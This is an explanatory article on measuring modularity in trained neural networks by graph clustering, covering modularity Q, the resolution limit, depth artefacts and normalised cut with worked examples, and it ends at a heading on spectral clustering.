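# Measuring modularity in neural networks: graph clustering of weights and activations, and how the scores mislead

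## How a trained network becomes a graph

Modularity in an artificial neural network is the degree to which the network divides into parts that do separable pieces of its work. To measure it, researchers often borrow methods from network science, which represents systems as graphs, or points joined by lines. They convert the trained network into a graph, run an algorithm that sorts the points into groups with strong links within groups and weak links between them, and compute a score for how cleanly the groups separate. The procedure is automatic and doesn't require guessing the parts beforehand. But the score measures the structure of the graph, and whether it also reflects how the network works depends on how the researchers built the graph.

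The network itself is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its units, the neurons, sit in layers, and each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the activations of the layer before. It multiplies every incoming activation by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The usual choice of function is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron with incoming activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and bias $b$ therefore has the activation

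$$\max(0,\; w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b).$$

Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's outputs fit the training examples. Nobody assigns roles to particular neurons. In the simplest design, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what trained networks compute. Single neurons are a poor unit of explanation because there are too many of them and, as *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) points out, few mean anything in isolation. If a network were made of modules, an analyst could study each one and then combine the findings. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) gives this as its motive. There is some evidence that modules exist even where no one designed them. *Quantifying Local Specialization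 in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) cites a sub-network, which earlier researchers found by hand, that detects cars by combining neurons that respond to parts of cars. Finding modules by hand is slow, and graph clustering is an attempt to automate the search.

### Neurons as nodes, weights as edges

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. Each edge can have an edge weight, a non-negative number for the strength of the link. The obvious way to turn a neural network into a graph is to treat neurons as nodes and connections as edges. Connections in a neural network run one way, from earlier layers to later ones, but Amer and Maul (2019) note in *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* that most researchers ignore this and use undirected graphs because they are simpler to handle.

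Filan and colleagues introduced the method that much later work follows. For an MLP, they treat every neuron as a numbered node, including the input pixels and output scores, and join two neurons with an edge only if they are in adjacent layers. The edge weight is the absolute value of the network's weight, so connections of 0.7 and −0.7 both become edges of 0.7. The adjacency matrix $A$ is a square table with one row and one column per node, in which $A_{ij}$ is the edge weight between nodes $i$ and $j$, or zero if there is no edge. Some of their networks had been pruned by setting small weights to zero, which can leave a neuron with no connections. They left those neurons out of the graph because they no longer did anything.

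Their main MLPs had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and classified 28-by-28-pixel images into ten classes. The graph of each network therefore had 1,818 nodes and, before pruning, just under 400,000 edges.

Convolutional networks need an extra step. Such a network slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across the image, and each kernel produces a channel, which is a map of how strongly one pattern appears at each position. Both Berkeley papers count a whole channel as one node, which makes sense because a channel applies the same weights everywhere. A two-dimensional slice of a kernel, say 3 by 3, connects an input channel to an output channel, and its nine weights must be reduced to one edge weight. Filan and colleagues use the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values. For example, a slice that detects vertical edges might have three rows of 1, 0, −1. Its entries add up to zero,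 but its L1 norm, and therefore the edge weight, is 6. They got much the same results with the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares. They cluster only the hidden convolutional layers, omitting the input and the fully connected layers at the end.

Many convolutional networks also have batch normalisation between layers, which rescales each channel to a standard spread and then multiplies it by a learned factor $\gamma$. The raw kernel then gives a misleading idea of how strong a connection is, because the next operation divides its size away. Hod and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the weights by

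$$\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the running standard deviation of the channel and $\varepsilon$ a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the slice above feeds a channel with $\sigma = 3$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, its edge weight drops from 6 to about 1. They had to make a further decision for residual networks, where skip connections carry one layer's output past the next layer to a later one. A unit that feeds several layers in this way counts as several separate neurons.

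Other groups build the graph differently. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) studies a recurrent network, in which a layer feeds back into itself and two neurons can have a different weight in each direction. It adds the absolute values of the two weights to get one undirected edge. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) takes its nodes from a single layer. It rescales each neuron's incoming weights to unit length, takes absolute values, and groups neurons that draw on similar inputs, so two neurons can be in the same cluster without being connected. All these graphs come from weights, but their scores are not directly comparable.

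### What the graph leaves out

The translation discards four things: sign, direction, biases and data.

Sign matters because connections can cancel. Suppose a neuron receives weight 1 from one neuron and −1 from another, and the two senders always have equal activations. Their joint effect is zero, yet the graph contains two edges of weight 1, just as it would if the connections reinforced each other. Hod and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis cannot distinguish positive associations from negative ones.

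The loss of direction can distort the clusters. Soligo and colleagues applied the Louvain algorithm, a popular clustering method from network science, to small MLPs that steer an agent around a grid. The clusters often spanned too few layers and cut across the direction in which information moves. The researchers attribute this to the many connections that fan out from each input and to the layered wiring, which differs from that of the social networks people usually analyze with such algorithms.

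The graph doesn't have to discard the sign and direction of connections. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) defines a modularity score that keeps both. The score rises when groups contain more positive connections than expected by chance, falls when they contain more negative ones, and treats incoming and outgoing connections separately. Undirected, unsigned graphs remain in use mostly because the standard algorithms need them. Spectral clustering, the method in both Berkeley papers, requires an undirected graph with non-negative edges.

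The adjacency matrix doesn't include biases, so two networks that differ only in their biases have the same graph, even if one has biases so negative that half its ReLU neurons always output zero.

Leaving out the data is partly deliberate, since it lets a researcher analyse a network without running it. But it also means that a strong weight from a neuron that is almost always inactive counts in full. An alternative is to connect neurons whose activations rise and fall together over a set of inputs, which takes the data into account but produces a different graph with its own problems.

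### Clusters and modules

A cluster is a group of neurons that a clustering algorithm returns, while a module is a group of neurons that does a separable part of the network's work. Papers often use the same word for both. The two are easy to confuse because an algorithm that must return twelve groups will return twelve whether or not they reflect the graph's real structure. Amer and Maul make this complaint about the older graph-partitioning methods of computer science, which split a graph into a requested number of pieces.

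The same ambiguity affects "modularity". Amer and Maul call a network modular if its pattern of connections allows it to be divided into subnetworks. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) instead defines modularity by function. A system has some functional specialisation if a function consistently recruits only one part of it, and counts as modular if that specialisation is very pronounced. It is safer to use "structural modularity" for separation in the pattern of weights, and "functional specialisation" for different groups of neurons doing different sub-tasks, which can be shown only by observing the network's behaviour or intervening on the network.

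Neuroscientists have a demanding test for functional modularity called double dissociation. Damage to region A impairs one ability and spares another, while damage to region B does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, apply this test to artificial networks, where a researcher can "damage" a group of neurons by setting its activations to zero.

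The results of Saha and colleagues also cast doubt on using neurons as nodes. They trained recurrent networks on eleven small cognitive tasks and looked for a double dissociation between two tasks with no computation in common. In networks with a smooth relative of ReLU as the activation function, zeroing groups of neurons gave a clear dissociation, with a score of 0.59 on their index. In networks with tanh, an S-shaped function, the same procedure scored 0.00. They then allowed the groups to be subspaces, meaning sets of directions that each mix many neurons, and the tanh networks scored up to 0.47. The two computations were therefore separable, but no division of the neurons would have separated them, and clustering a graph whose nodes are neurons can only divide neurons. However, they fitted the subspaces to two tasks chosen in advance, and a clustering algorithm doesn't have that information.

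### Choosing nodes in a transformer

The choice of node is harder still in a transformer, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each, called the residual stream. Its layers contain attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP neurons, which work on one token at a time. Every head and MLP neuron takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it, so no weight directly connects a component in layer 3 to one in layer 4. The rule "join neurons in adjacent layers" therefore can't be applied, and a component in layer 3 can affect one in layer 11 as readily as one in layer 4.

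One could make each number in the stream a node, since these are the coordinates that all the components share. But, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes, a single coordinate can take part in several features, the variables that the model computes with. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, uses the components themselves instead: heads, MLP neurons, and the matrices that convert tokens into the stream and back. For the edge weight he takes a coupling coefficient,

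$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F},$$

where $W$ is the matrix through which the earlier component adds to the stream, $R$ the matrix through which the later one takes from it, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ the square root of the sum of squared entries. $C$ runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the later component takes its input from the directions in which the earlier one puts its output. Between two MLP neurons it is simply the absolute cosine of the angle between the two directions.

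GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 144 attention heads. Each head can influence a head in a later layer through three channels, so there are 28,512 candidate edges. Almost no coupling is exactly zero, because even randomly oriented components overlap a little (the average of $C^2$ is then 1/768, where 768 is the width of the residual stream). Wang kept the 1,051 edges that stood out statistically from others of their kind. The median kept edge spans five layers, so a graph restricted to adjacent layers would have missed most of them.

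Heads may not be the right unit either. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the weight matrices of attention layers into smaller pieces and finds that a piece with one recognisable function usually spans several heads. *Beyond Components* (2025) finds directions with separate functions inside single heads. In one head, different directions separate meanings, pick out salient entities and start sequences. On this evidence, a head can be too small or too large a unit. Most work on clusterability has studied MLPs and convolutional networks, where the candidates for nodes are at least clear.

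### A graph of eight neurons

A very small network is enough to show how researchers measure a division. Take two layers of four neurons each. In each layer, neurons 1 and 2 belong to group I and neurons 3 and 4 to group II. Connections within a group have weight 1, and connections between groups have weight $e$, somewhere between 0 and 1. The weights from the first layer to the second are then

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & e & e \\ 1 & 1 & e & e \\ e & e & 1 & 1 \\ e & e & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

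The full adjacency matrix is 8 by 8, with $W$ in one corner, its transpose $W^T$ in the opposite corner, and zeros elsewhere because no edge joins neurons of the same layer.

The degree of a node is the sum of its edge weights. Each neuron here has two edges of weight 1 and two of weight $e$, so every degree is $2 + 2e$. The volume of a cluster is the sum of the degrees of its nodes. Group I has four neurons, so its volume is $8 + 8e$. An edge inside the cluster counts twice toward the volume, once from each end, and an edge that leaves the cluster counts once.

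A partition assigns every node to exactly one cluster. The inside share $f$ of a partition is the fraction of all edge weight that lies within clusters. With groups I and II as the two clusters, eight edges of weight 1 lie inside and eight of weight $e$ run between, so

$$f = \frac{8}{8 + 8e} = \frac{1}{1+e}.$$

For $e = 0.1$ this gives 0.909, and for $e = 0.5$ it gives 0.667. Other partitions of the same graph do very differently:

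| Partition of the eight neurons | $f$ at $e = 0.1$ | $f$ at $e = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Group I and group II | 0.909 | 0.667 |
| Neurons 1 and 3 of both layers; neurons 2 and 4 of both layers | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First layer; second layer | 0 | 0 |
| All eight in one cluster | 1 | 1 |

The bottom row shows that a high inside share does not by itself indicate a good division, because the share is highest when the network is not divided at all. Amer and Maul give the same warning.

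Small changes in definition also change the score. Soligo and colleagues compute an "isolation" for each cluster, the weight inside it divided by the weight inside plus the weight that crosses its boundary, and then average over clusters. In the eight-neuron graph, this average is $4/(4 + 8e)$. At $e = 0.1$ it is 0.833, while the inside share is 0.909. Isolation is lower for the same graph and partition because every crossing edge counts against both of the clusters it touches.

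Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, trained a larger version of this example. Their network had two densely connected blocks of 25 neurons, with a fraction $p$ of the possible connections between them. Each block received its own image of a digit, and the task required roughly one bit of information to pass between the blocks. The inside share of the connections is $1/(1+p)$, the formula above with $p$ in place of $e$. Even with $f$ above 0.9, where the two clusters look well separated, the blocks showed only weak specialisation on three different measures. Specialisation rose sharply only when almost no connections remained between them.

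An ordinary trained network is far from that kind of separation. Density is the share of the edges allowed by the architecture that are present. The eight-neuron graph has density 1 for any $e$ above zero and density 0.5 when $e$ is exactly zero. Real layers resemble the first case, because training adjusts weights in small real-valued steps and almost never leaves one at exactly zero, unless someone prunes the network or deletes the edges below some threshold. Every partition of such a layer therefore cuts many edges. If each of $k$ clusters takes an equal share of two fully connected layers, a fraction $1 - 1/k$ of the edges between the layers crosses from one cluster to another, which is half for two clusters and eleven in twelve for the twelve clusters that Filan and colleagues use. Only the sizes of the weights can then favour one such division over another. The inside share $f$ therefore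 has to be judged against its value when nothing separates the groups, which is 0.5 for the eight-neuron graph (at $e = 1$).

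## The modularity score Q

The modularity score Q is the share of a network's edges that fall within the clusters of a partition, minus the share expected by chance. Newman and Girvan introduced it in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks* (2004) to judge whether a division was good, because their clustering algorithm always returned one, even for a completely random network.

### The inside share minus chance

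For a graph divided into $k$ clusters,

$$Q = \sum_{s=1}^{k}\left[\frac{w_s}{m} - \left(\frac{v_s}{2m}\right)^2\right],$$

where $m$ is the total edge weight of the graph, $w_s$ the edge weight inside cluster $s$, and $v_s$ the volume of that cluster. The terms $w_s/m$ add up to the inside share $f$. The squared terms are the chance part. Suppose someone cuts every edge in the middle and joins the loose ends again at random, so that each node keeps its degree. A fraction $v_s/2m$ of the ends belongs to cluster $s$, and an edge lies inside the cluster if both its ends do, which happens with probability $(v_s/2m)^2$. This randomly rewired graph is the null model, the random network with which one compares the measured score.

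*Modularity and community structure in networks* (Newman, 2006) applies the same reasoning to single pairs of nodes. If nodes $i$ and $j$ have degrees $d_i$ and $d_j$, the expected edge weight between them is $d_i d_j/2m$. In the eight-neuron graph at $e = 0.1$, every degree is 2.2 and $m$ is 8.8, so the expected weight is 0.275 for every pair. Connected neurons have an edge weight of 1 if they are in the same group, well above the expected weight, and 0.1 if they are in different groups, well below it.

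When all clusters have the same volume, each holds a fraction $1/k$ of the ends. The chance part is then $k \times 1/k^2$, and the formula shrinks to

$$Q = f - \frac{1}{k}.$$

For groups I and II this gives 0.909 − 0.5 = 0.409 at $e = 0.1$, and 0.667 − 0.5 = 0.167 at $e = 0.5$. The other partitions from the earlier table no longer look good:

| Partition of the eight neurons | Chance part | Q at $e = 0.1$ | Q at $e = 0.5$ |
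|---|---|---|---|
| Group I and group II | 0.5 | 0.409 | 0.167 |
| Neurons 1 and 3 of both layers; neurons 2 and 4 of both layers | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| First layer; second layer | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| All eight in one cluster | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Newman and Girvan tested the score on graphs with clusters they had planted. One had 64 nodes in four groups, and each node had on average six edges to its own group and two to the others. The formula gives 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 for such a graph, and Q peaked at about 0.5 when their algorithm had split the graph into the four groups. They report that Q typically falls between 0.3 and 0.7 for real networks with clear clusters.

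Those figures have become a rule of thumb, but the maximum Q varies between networks. Since $f$ cannot exceed 1, two clusters of equal volume cannot score above 0.5, while twelve can reach 0.917. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009) show in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* that the highest Q tends to rise with the number of nodes and clusters, and they advise against comparing it across networks of different sizes. One graph of 118 million web pages scored at least 0.984, which they think may only mean that the graph is very unlike a random one. Sparse random graphs can also score high.

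### Searching for the best partition

The Q of a network usually means the highest Q over all its partitions. Even eight nodes allow 4,140 partitions, and the number grows faster than exponentially. Finding the highest Q is NP-hard, so nobody expects an efficient exact method. Researchers use heuristics, which find a good partition but may miss the best. *A Comprehensive Review of Core-Periphery and Community Detection Paradigms* (2025) describes an early one that builds up clusters greedily and computes Q at each step.

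Newman's 2006 method subtracts the expected weight from each entry of the adjacency matrix, which gives the modularity matrix $B_{ij} = A_{ij} - d_i d_j/2m$. It then computes the leading eigenvector of $B$, the one with the largest eigenvalue, and splits the nodes by the sign of their entries in it. In the eight-neuron graph, this vector has one value for all of group I and the opposite value for all of group II, so a single split recovers the groups. Its eigenvalue is $2 - 2e$. At $e = 1$ the eigenvalue is zero, no split has a positive Q, and the method leaves the graph whole. To find more than two clusters, the method divides the parts again and stops when no further split raises Q.

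Louvain, the method that Soligo and colleagues applied to their grid agents, is faster. It starts with every node in a cluster of its own and goes through the nodes one at a time. For each node $i$ it computes the change in Q from joining each neighbouring cluster $C$,

$$\Delta Q = \frac{w_{iC}}{m} - \frac{d_i\, v_C}{2m^2},$$

where $w_{iC}$ is the edge weight between the node and the cluster, and makes the move with the largest gain. At $e = 0.1$, the first neuron of layer one would gain 0.082 by joining a second-layer neuron of its own group and lose 0.020 by joining one from the other group. When no single move helps any more, Louvain collapses each cluster into one node and repeats the procedure on the smaller graph, until Q stops rising.

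Louvain can produce disconnected clusters, because a node that links two halves of a cluster can move to another cluster and leave the halves with no connection. Traag, Waltman and van Eck published Leiden in 2019 to fix this. Leiden splits each cluster into well-connected pieces and collapses those pieces rather than the whole cluster, so later rounds can still separate them. This guarantees that every cluster is connected, but it doesn't guarantee the highest Q, and Louvain's results can also be improved. *Geometry & Geography of Complex Networks* (Boucherie, 2025) raises Q further by cutting the tree of merges at different heights in different branches.

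### The resolution limit

The partition with the highest Q isn't always the natural one, so even a perfect search can give a poor answer. Fortunato and Barthélemy show this in *Resolution limit in community detection* (2007) with a ring of cliques, which are groups of nodes where every node has an edge to every other node in the group. In a ring of 30 five-node cliques, with a single edge connecting each clique to the next, the cliques are the obvious clusters. Each has ten internal edges, so the ring has 300 edges inside cliques and only 30 between them.

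With every clique as its own cluster, the inside share is 300/330 and there are 30 equal clusters:

$$Q = 0.909 - \frac{1}{30} = 0.876.$$

Now merge neighbouring cliques in pairs. Fifteen of the connecting edges become internal, and the number of clusters halves:

$$Q = \frac{315}{330} - \frac{1}{15} = 0.955 - 0.067 = 0.888.$$

The merged partition scores higher, although the two cliques in each pair share only one edge.

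This happens because merging two clusters raises Q whenever the edge weight between them is more than the null model predicts, which is $v_1v_2/2m$. Each clique has volume 22, so the prediction is 22 × 22/660 = 0.73 edges, less than the one real edge between neighboring cliques. The prediction shrinks as the rest of the graph grows, so whether merging two cliques raises Q depends on how many other cliques are in the ring. In a ring of 20 such cliques, the prediction is 1.1 edges, and the cliques stay separate.

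Fortunato and Barthélemy derive the size below which clusters get merged. If two equal clusters have one edge between them and one edge each to the rest of the graph, the partition with the highest Q merges them when each has fewer than about $\sqrt{m/2}$ internal edges. For the ring of 30 cliques, this threshold is 12.8, and each clique has only ten internal edges, so they are merged. Clusters with many outside links can be merged at much larger sizes, up to a quarter of all the edges in the graph.

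They found the effect in all five real networks they examined. One was the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, with 306 neurons and 2,345 links. The best partition they found had four clusters and a Q of 0.402. Clustering inside each of the four gave 15 smaller groups in total. Each had more internal links than chance predicts, but the Q of this finer partition was lower, at 0.361. *Community detection in graphs* (2009), a long review of the field, describes the practical impact as large because the clusters in real graphs usually differ widely in size.

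Multiplying the chance part of Q by a larger factor brings out smaller clusters. Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues show in *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach* that this only moves the resolution limit, and they know of no principle for choosing the factor. A single factor probably can't find all the clusters when their sizes vary a lot. *Tolerating the Community Detection Resolution Limit with Edge Weighting* (2009), however, argues that suitable edge weights make it possible to find smaller clusters with Q.

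Good and colleagues modified the ring so that each clique's outside weight was spread over all the other cliques, without changing the total weight inside or between cliques. After this change, merging cliques never raised Q. An unpruned neural network looks more like this modified graph, since nearly every neuron has some connection to every neuron in the next layer, so the resolution limit is probably a bigger problem for heavily pruned networks.

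### Many partitions with nearly the same score

Another fault, which Good and colleagues describe in the same paper, is a bigger problem for dense weighted graphs. If a graph has $k$ well-separated clusters of equal volume, merging two of them lowers Q by at most $2/k^2$, which is 0.005 for 20 clusters. The right partition therefore scores barely higher than one with two clusters wrongly merged, and there are many ways to merge clusters. If the clusters form a chain, each of the $k-1$ links between neighbours can be cut or left, which gives $2^{k-1}$ partitions, over half a million for 20 clusters. If every cluster touches every other, there are far more. So the better a graph divides into many clusters, the harder it is to find the best partition among the many that score almost as well.

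These high-scoring partitions can differ in important ways. Good and colleagues sampled them for a bacterium's 482-node metabolic network and measured how far they disagreed. Almost half of the disagreement was over which nodes belonged to the two largest clusters. Running Louvain many times doesn't reveal the full range of variation. One summary statistic, the average number of internal edges per node in a cluster, had less than half the spread across Louvain's partitions that it had across those from a slower, more thorough search.

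This problem has little effect on the highest score, since many partitions come close to it, but it can make the list of which neurons belong together unreliable, and interpretability researchers need that list. Good and colleagues expect Q to work well when a network is small and has only a few clusters, none of which overlap or nest inside one another.

### Fitted statistical models

Tiago Peixoto, a network scientist, goes further and argues that researchers should stop looking for clusters by maximising Q. He proposes that they instead fit a statistical model of how the graph formed. In the stochastic block model, every node belongs to a group, and the probability of an edge between two nodes depends only on their groups. Researchers then look for the grouping that best explains the observed edges, with a penalty for each added group. If the edges are random, extra groups don't improve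 the fit enough to outweigh the penalty, so the method returns a single group. Maximising Q has no such safeguard, so in Peixoto's view it can find clusters in noise and, because of the resolution limit, also miss real ones.

Newman defended Q in 2006 by citing a comparison on computer-generated networks, in which maximising Q had beaten every other method the testers knew of, mostly by a wide margin. In 2016 he added the theoretical argument that maximising Q with the adjustable factor gives the same answer as fitting a simple block model in which all groups are alike, provided the factor has the right value. This gives Q a statistical footing, but ordinary Q assumes the right value is 1 whatever the data. Good and colleagues, who criticise Q, find block models promising but note that they can take more computation, be harder to interpret, and have many near-equal optima of their own.

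A more modest defence is that Q only describes a partition, not where the graph came from. That is fair when the partition comes from an independent source, such as an experiment that shows which neurons serve which task. It is less convincing when someone searches through thousands of partitions, reports the highest Q, and takes it as evidence of modules.

### Why layers raise the score

All of this applies to graphs in general. Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017) identify a further problem for layered neural networks in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*. Standard clustering methods assume that nodes in the same cluster tend to connect to each other, as friends do in a social network, but neurons in the same layer never connect, however similar their roles.

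The null model behind Q does not account for the fact that the architecture allows edges only between adjacent layers. In the eight-neuron graph, the expected weight between two neurons in the same layer is 0.275, the same as for any other pair, although no such edge can exist. In deeper networks, most of the expected weight falls between neurons that cannot be connected. For six layers joined by five weight matrices of equal total weight, 32 per cent of the expected weight falls between adjacent layers, and the other 68 per cent falls within layers or between non-adjacent layers.

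As a result, a deep network gets a high Q just for being deep. Take a network with $L$ weight matrices of equal total weight and cut it at mid-depth, so that the early layers form one cluster and the late layers the other. The cut severs one matrix out of $L$, so the inside share is $1 - 1/L$. The two clusters have equal volume, so the chance part is 1/2, and

$$Q = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{L}.$$

(The n-cut of this partition, another common score, where lower values mean better separation, is $2/L$.) With $L = 5$, $Q$ is 0.3, which is already in Newman and Girvan's typical range for real clusters. But the derivation doesn't depend on what the network has learned. It holds even if every weight has the same size, in which case the neurons within each layer are interchangeable and the network has no functional parts.

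More depth allows more cuts. Slicing the same uniform network into $k$ slabs of equal volume severs $k - 1$ matrices and gives

$$Q = 1 - \frac{k-1}{L} - \frac{1}{k}.$$

With 50 matrices and seven slabs, this is 0.74.

Unequal layers don't remove the effect. The main MLPs of Filan and colleagues had five weight matrices, and the first held half of all the edges because the input images have 784 pixels. Filan and colleagues measured n-cut, not Q, but if every weight in that architecture were the same size, splitting the network between the first and second hidden layers would give a Q of 0.32.

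The artefact can also hide real structure. Extend the eight-neuron example to six layers of four neurons, with the same weights in all five matrices:

| Partition of the six-layer network | Q at $e = 0.1$ | Q at $e = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Group I and group II | 0.409 | 0.167 |
| First three layers; last three layers | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Both cuts at once (four clusters) | 0.477 | 0.283 |

At $e = 0.5$, the cut by depth has a higher Q than the division into groups, so a search for the highest Q would miss the groups. At $e = 0.1$, the groups are much clearer, but splitting each of them in half would still raise Q. This may partly explain why Soligo and colleagues found that Louvain's clusters spanned too few layers.

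### Corrections for layered networks

The direct remedy is a null model that allows edges only where the architecture does. Michael Barber proposed one in 2007 for bipartite graphs, which have two kinds of node and edges only between different kinds. Two adjacent layers form such a graph. His expected weight is $d_i d_j/m$ for nodes of different kinds and zero for nodes of the same kind. In the eight-neuron graph at $e = 0.1$, the expected weight is zero within each layer and 0.55 between layers, which equals the average actual weight between them.

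In a deeper network one can apply the same rule to each weight matrix separately, using only a neuron's weights in that matrix as its degree. A cut between layers then adds nothing to the score, because the null model puts exactly as much weight in the cut matrix as the real network does. In the six-layer example, the score of the depth cut drops from 0.3 to 0. The division into groups still scores 0.409 or 0.167, and making both cuts now scores 0.327 or 0.133, so the division into groups scores highest at either value of $e$. This fixes only the depth artefact. Good and colleagues point out that near-equal optima persist in bipartite versions of Q.

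Watanabe and colleagues go further and define a cluster as neurons of one layer with similar connections to the layers before and after, so its members need not connect to each other. They set every weight whose absolute value is at or above a threshold to 1 and every other weight to 0, then fit a mixture model to one layer at a time. The model treats the neurons of a layer as a blend of several types. Each cluster $c$ has three sets of parameters: the probability $\pi_c$ that a neuron belongs to it, the probabilities $\tau_{c,i}$ that an incoming connection comes from neuron $i$ of the previous layer, and the probabilities $\tau'_{c,j}$ that an outgoing connection goes to neuron $j$ of the next layer.

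The algorithm starts without knowing the memberships or the parameters, so it alternates between estimating each. It begins with random parameters and uses each neuron's connections to calculate the probability that the neuron belongs to each cluster. It then recalculates the parameters from these probabilities, and repeats both steps 200 times. Since the result depends on the random start, Watanabe and colleagues run ten trials per layer and keep the one that fits best. They assign each neuron to its most probable cluster, then draw a "bundled connection" between two clusters in adjacent layers if enough of the possible connections between them are present. This reduces the network to a small diagram.

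To test this, they built a task with a known answer. They generated three unrelated data sets, each from its own small random network with 15 inputs, 15 hidden neurons and 15 outputs, and merged them into one data set with 45 inputs and 45 outputs. Then they trained a single network with 45 hidden neurons on the merged data, with a penalty that pushes unnecessary weights towards zero. The algorithm split the trained network into the three independent subnetworks. They then made the task harder by adding links between randomly chosen parts of the three generating networks. The algorithm still recovered the subnetworks almost correctly with up to seven added links, but failed from eight, by which point parts of different subnetworks shared too many connections.

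This is a good result, but the problem was easy. The three parts were unrelated, and the weight penalty had removed most of the connections between them before the clustering began. The test shows that the method can find separate subnetworks when training has produced them, but most tasks aren't made up of independent parts.

The mixture model doesn't produce a Q, so Watanabe and colleagues compute one from a new graph. In their shared-neighbour matrix, the edge weight between two neurons is the number of neurons that connect to both. Neurons in the same layer can now have edges, but neurons in adjacent layers can't, because they never share a neighbour, so the layer structure affects the score again. In a uniform, fully connected network with two layers of four neurons, the new graph splits into two disconnected parts, one per layer, and the partition into layers scores 0.5. This offset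 matters little when comparing networks of the same shape, as Watanabe and colleagues do, but it means the values can't be compared with ordinary Q.

Among 300 networks trained on a smaller version of the three-part task, those with a higher value of this Q tended to have lower error on new data, with a correlation of −0.58. This makes sense because connections between unrelated parts can only add noise to the predictions. Mixing the inputs of the three parts weakened the relation, and at the strongest mixing the correlation was slightly positive, at 0.14. On real data about Japanese municipalities, it was −0.03. The correlation also varied with the threshold. So a high Q went with good performance only when the task had separate parts.

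Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino later extended the model in *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (2018) to treat positive and negative connections separately and to handle neurons that have no connections in one direction. They also began to measure what the clusters do. They replaced one input at a time with its average value and recorded how much the activations in a cluster changed, then replaced the cluster's activations with their averages and recorded how much each output changed. This gave each cluster two lists of numbers, one for the inputs it depends on and one for the outputs it affects, neither of which can be read off the graph.

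## The normalised cut and spectral clustering

Filan and colleagues scored their partitions with the normalised cut, or n-cut, instead of Q. The n-cut measures how much of each cluster's edge weight leads out of the cluster, so a low value means well-separated clusters. *Normalized Cuts and Image Segmentation* (Shi and Malik, 2000) introduced the score in computer vision to divide pictures into regions, with pixels as nodes and large edge weights between nearby pixels of similar brightness.

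The obvious way to split a graph in two is the minimum cut, which severs as little edge weight as possible. It tends to slice off single nodes, because a node at the margin has few edges to sever. Shi and Malik therefore divide the severed weight by the volume of each cluster. For clusters $X_1, \dots, X_k$,

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)},$$

where $W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)$ is the edge weight between cluster $i$ and the rest of the graph. A single node has no edges inside its own cluster, so slicing it off adds 1 to the sum, the most that any cluster can add. Some texts halve the score. von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, puts a factor of 1/2 in the formula, while Filan and colleagues leave it out, as do all the figures below.

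Filan and colleagues also interpret n-cut in terms of a probability. Suppose we pick one of the $k$ clusters uniformly at random, then pick one of the edge ends attached to its nodes with probability proportional to edge weight. The probability that this edge leads out of the cluster is n-cut divided by $k$.

If all clusters have the same volume, this probability is simply the share of edge weight that crosses between clusters, so

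$$\text{n-cut} = k(1 - f).$$

For the eight-neuron graph the values are:

| Partition of the eight neurons | n-cut at $e = 0.1$ | n-cut at $e = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Group I and group II | 0.182 | 0.667 |
| Neurons 1 and 3 of both layers; neurons 2 and 4 of both layers | 1 | 1 |
| First layer; second layer | 2 | 2 |
| All eight in one cluster | 0 | 0 |

Putting the whole network in one cluster gives an n-cut of 0, the best possible score. Minimising n-cut therefore can't determine the number of clusters, $k$, which researchers have to fix beforehand.

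### Where n-cut and Q disagree

For clusters of equal volume, $f$ equals $Q + 1/k$, and n-cut becomes $(k-1) - kQ$. At a fixed $k$, the two scores then rank all such partitions in the same order. They part ways when the volumes differ. With two clusters of volumes $v_1$ and $v_2$, let $c$ be the edge weight between them and $E = v_1v_2/2m$ the weight that the null model of Q predicts there. A little algebra gives

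$$\text{n-cut} = \frac{c}{E}, \qquad Q = \frac{E - c}{m}.$$

N-cut is a ratio, while Q is a difference. A small cluster has a small $E$, which limits how much it can add to Q however isolated it is, but its n-cut ratio can still be close to zero.

We can see this by adding one neuron to each layer of the eight-neuron graph at $e = 0.5$. An edge of weight 1 joins the two new neurons, and edges of weight 0.01 join each of them to the four old neurons in the opposite layer.

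| Split of the ten neurons | n-cut | Q |
|---|---|---|
| New pair; old eight | 0.042 | 0.140 |
| Group I with the new pair; group II | 0.622 | 0.188 |

Splitting between the groups gives the better Q, but detaching the pair gives the better n-cut. Dividing all the new pair's edge weights by 1,000 leaves the pair with almost no effect on the network. Detaching it then gives a Q below 0.001, but the n-cut is still about 0.04, because the pair's volume has shrunk along with its outside connections.

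### Spectral clustering

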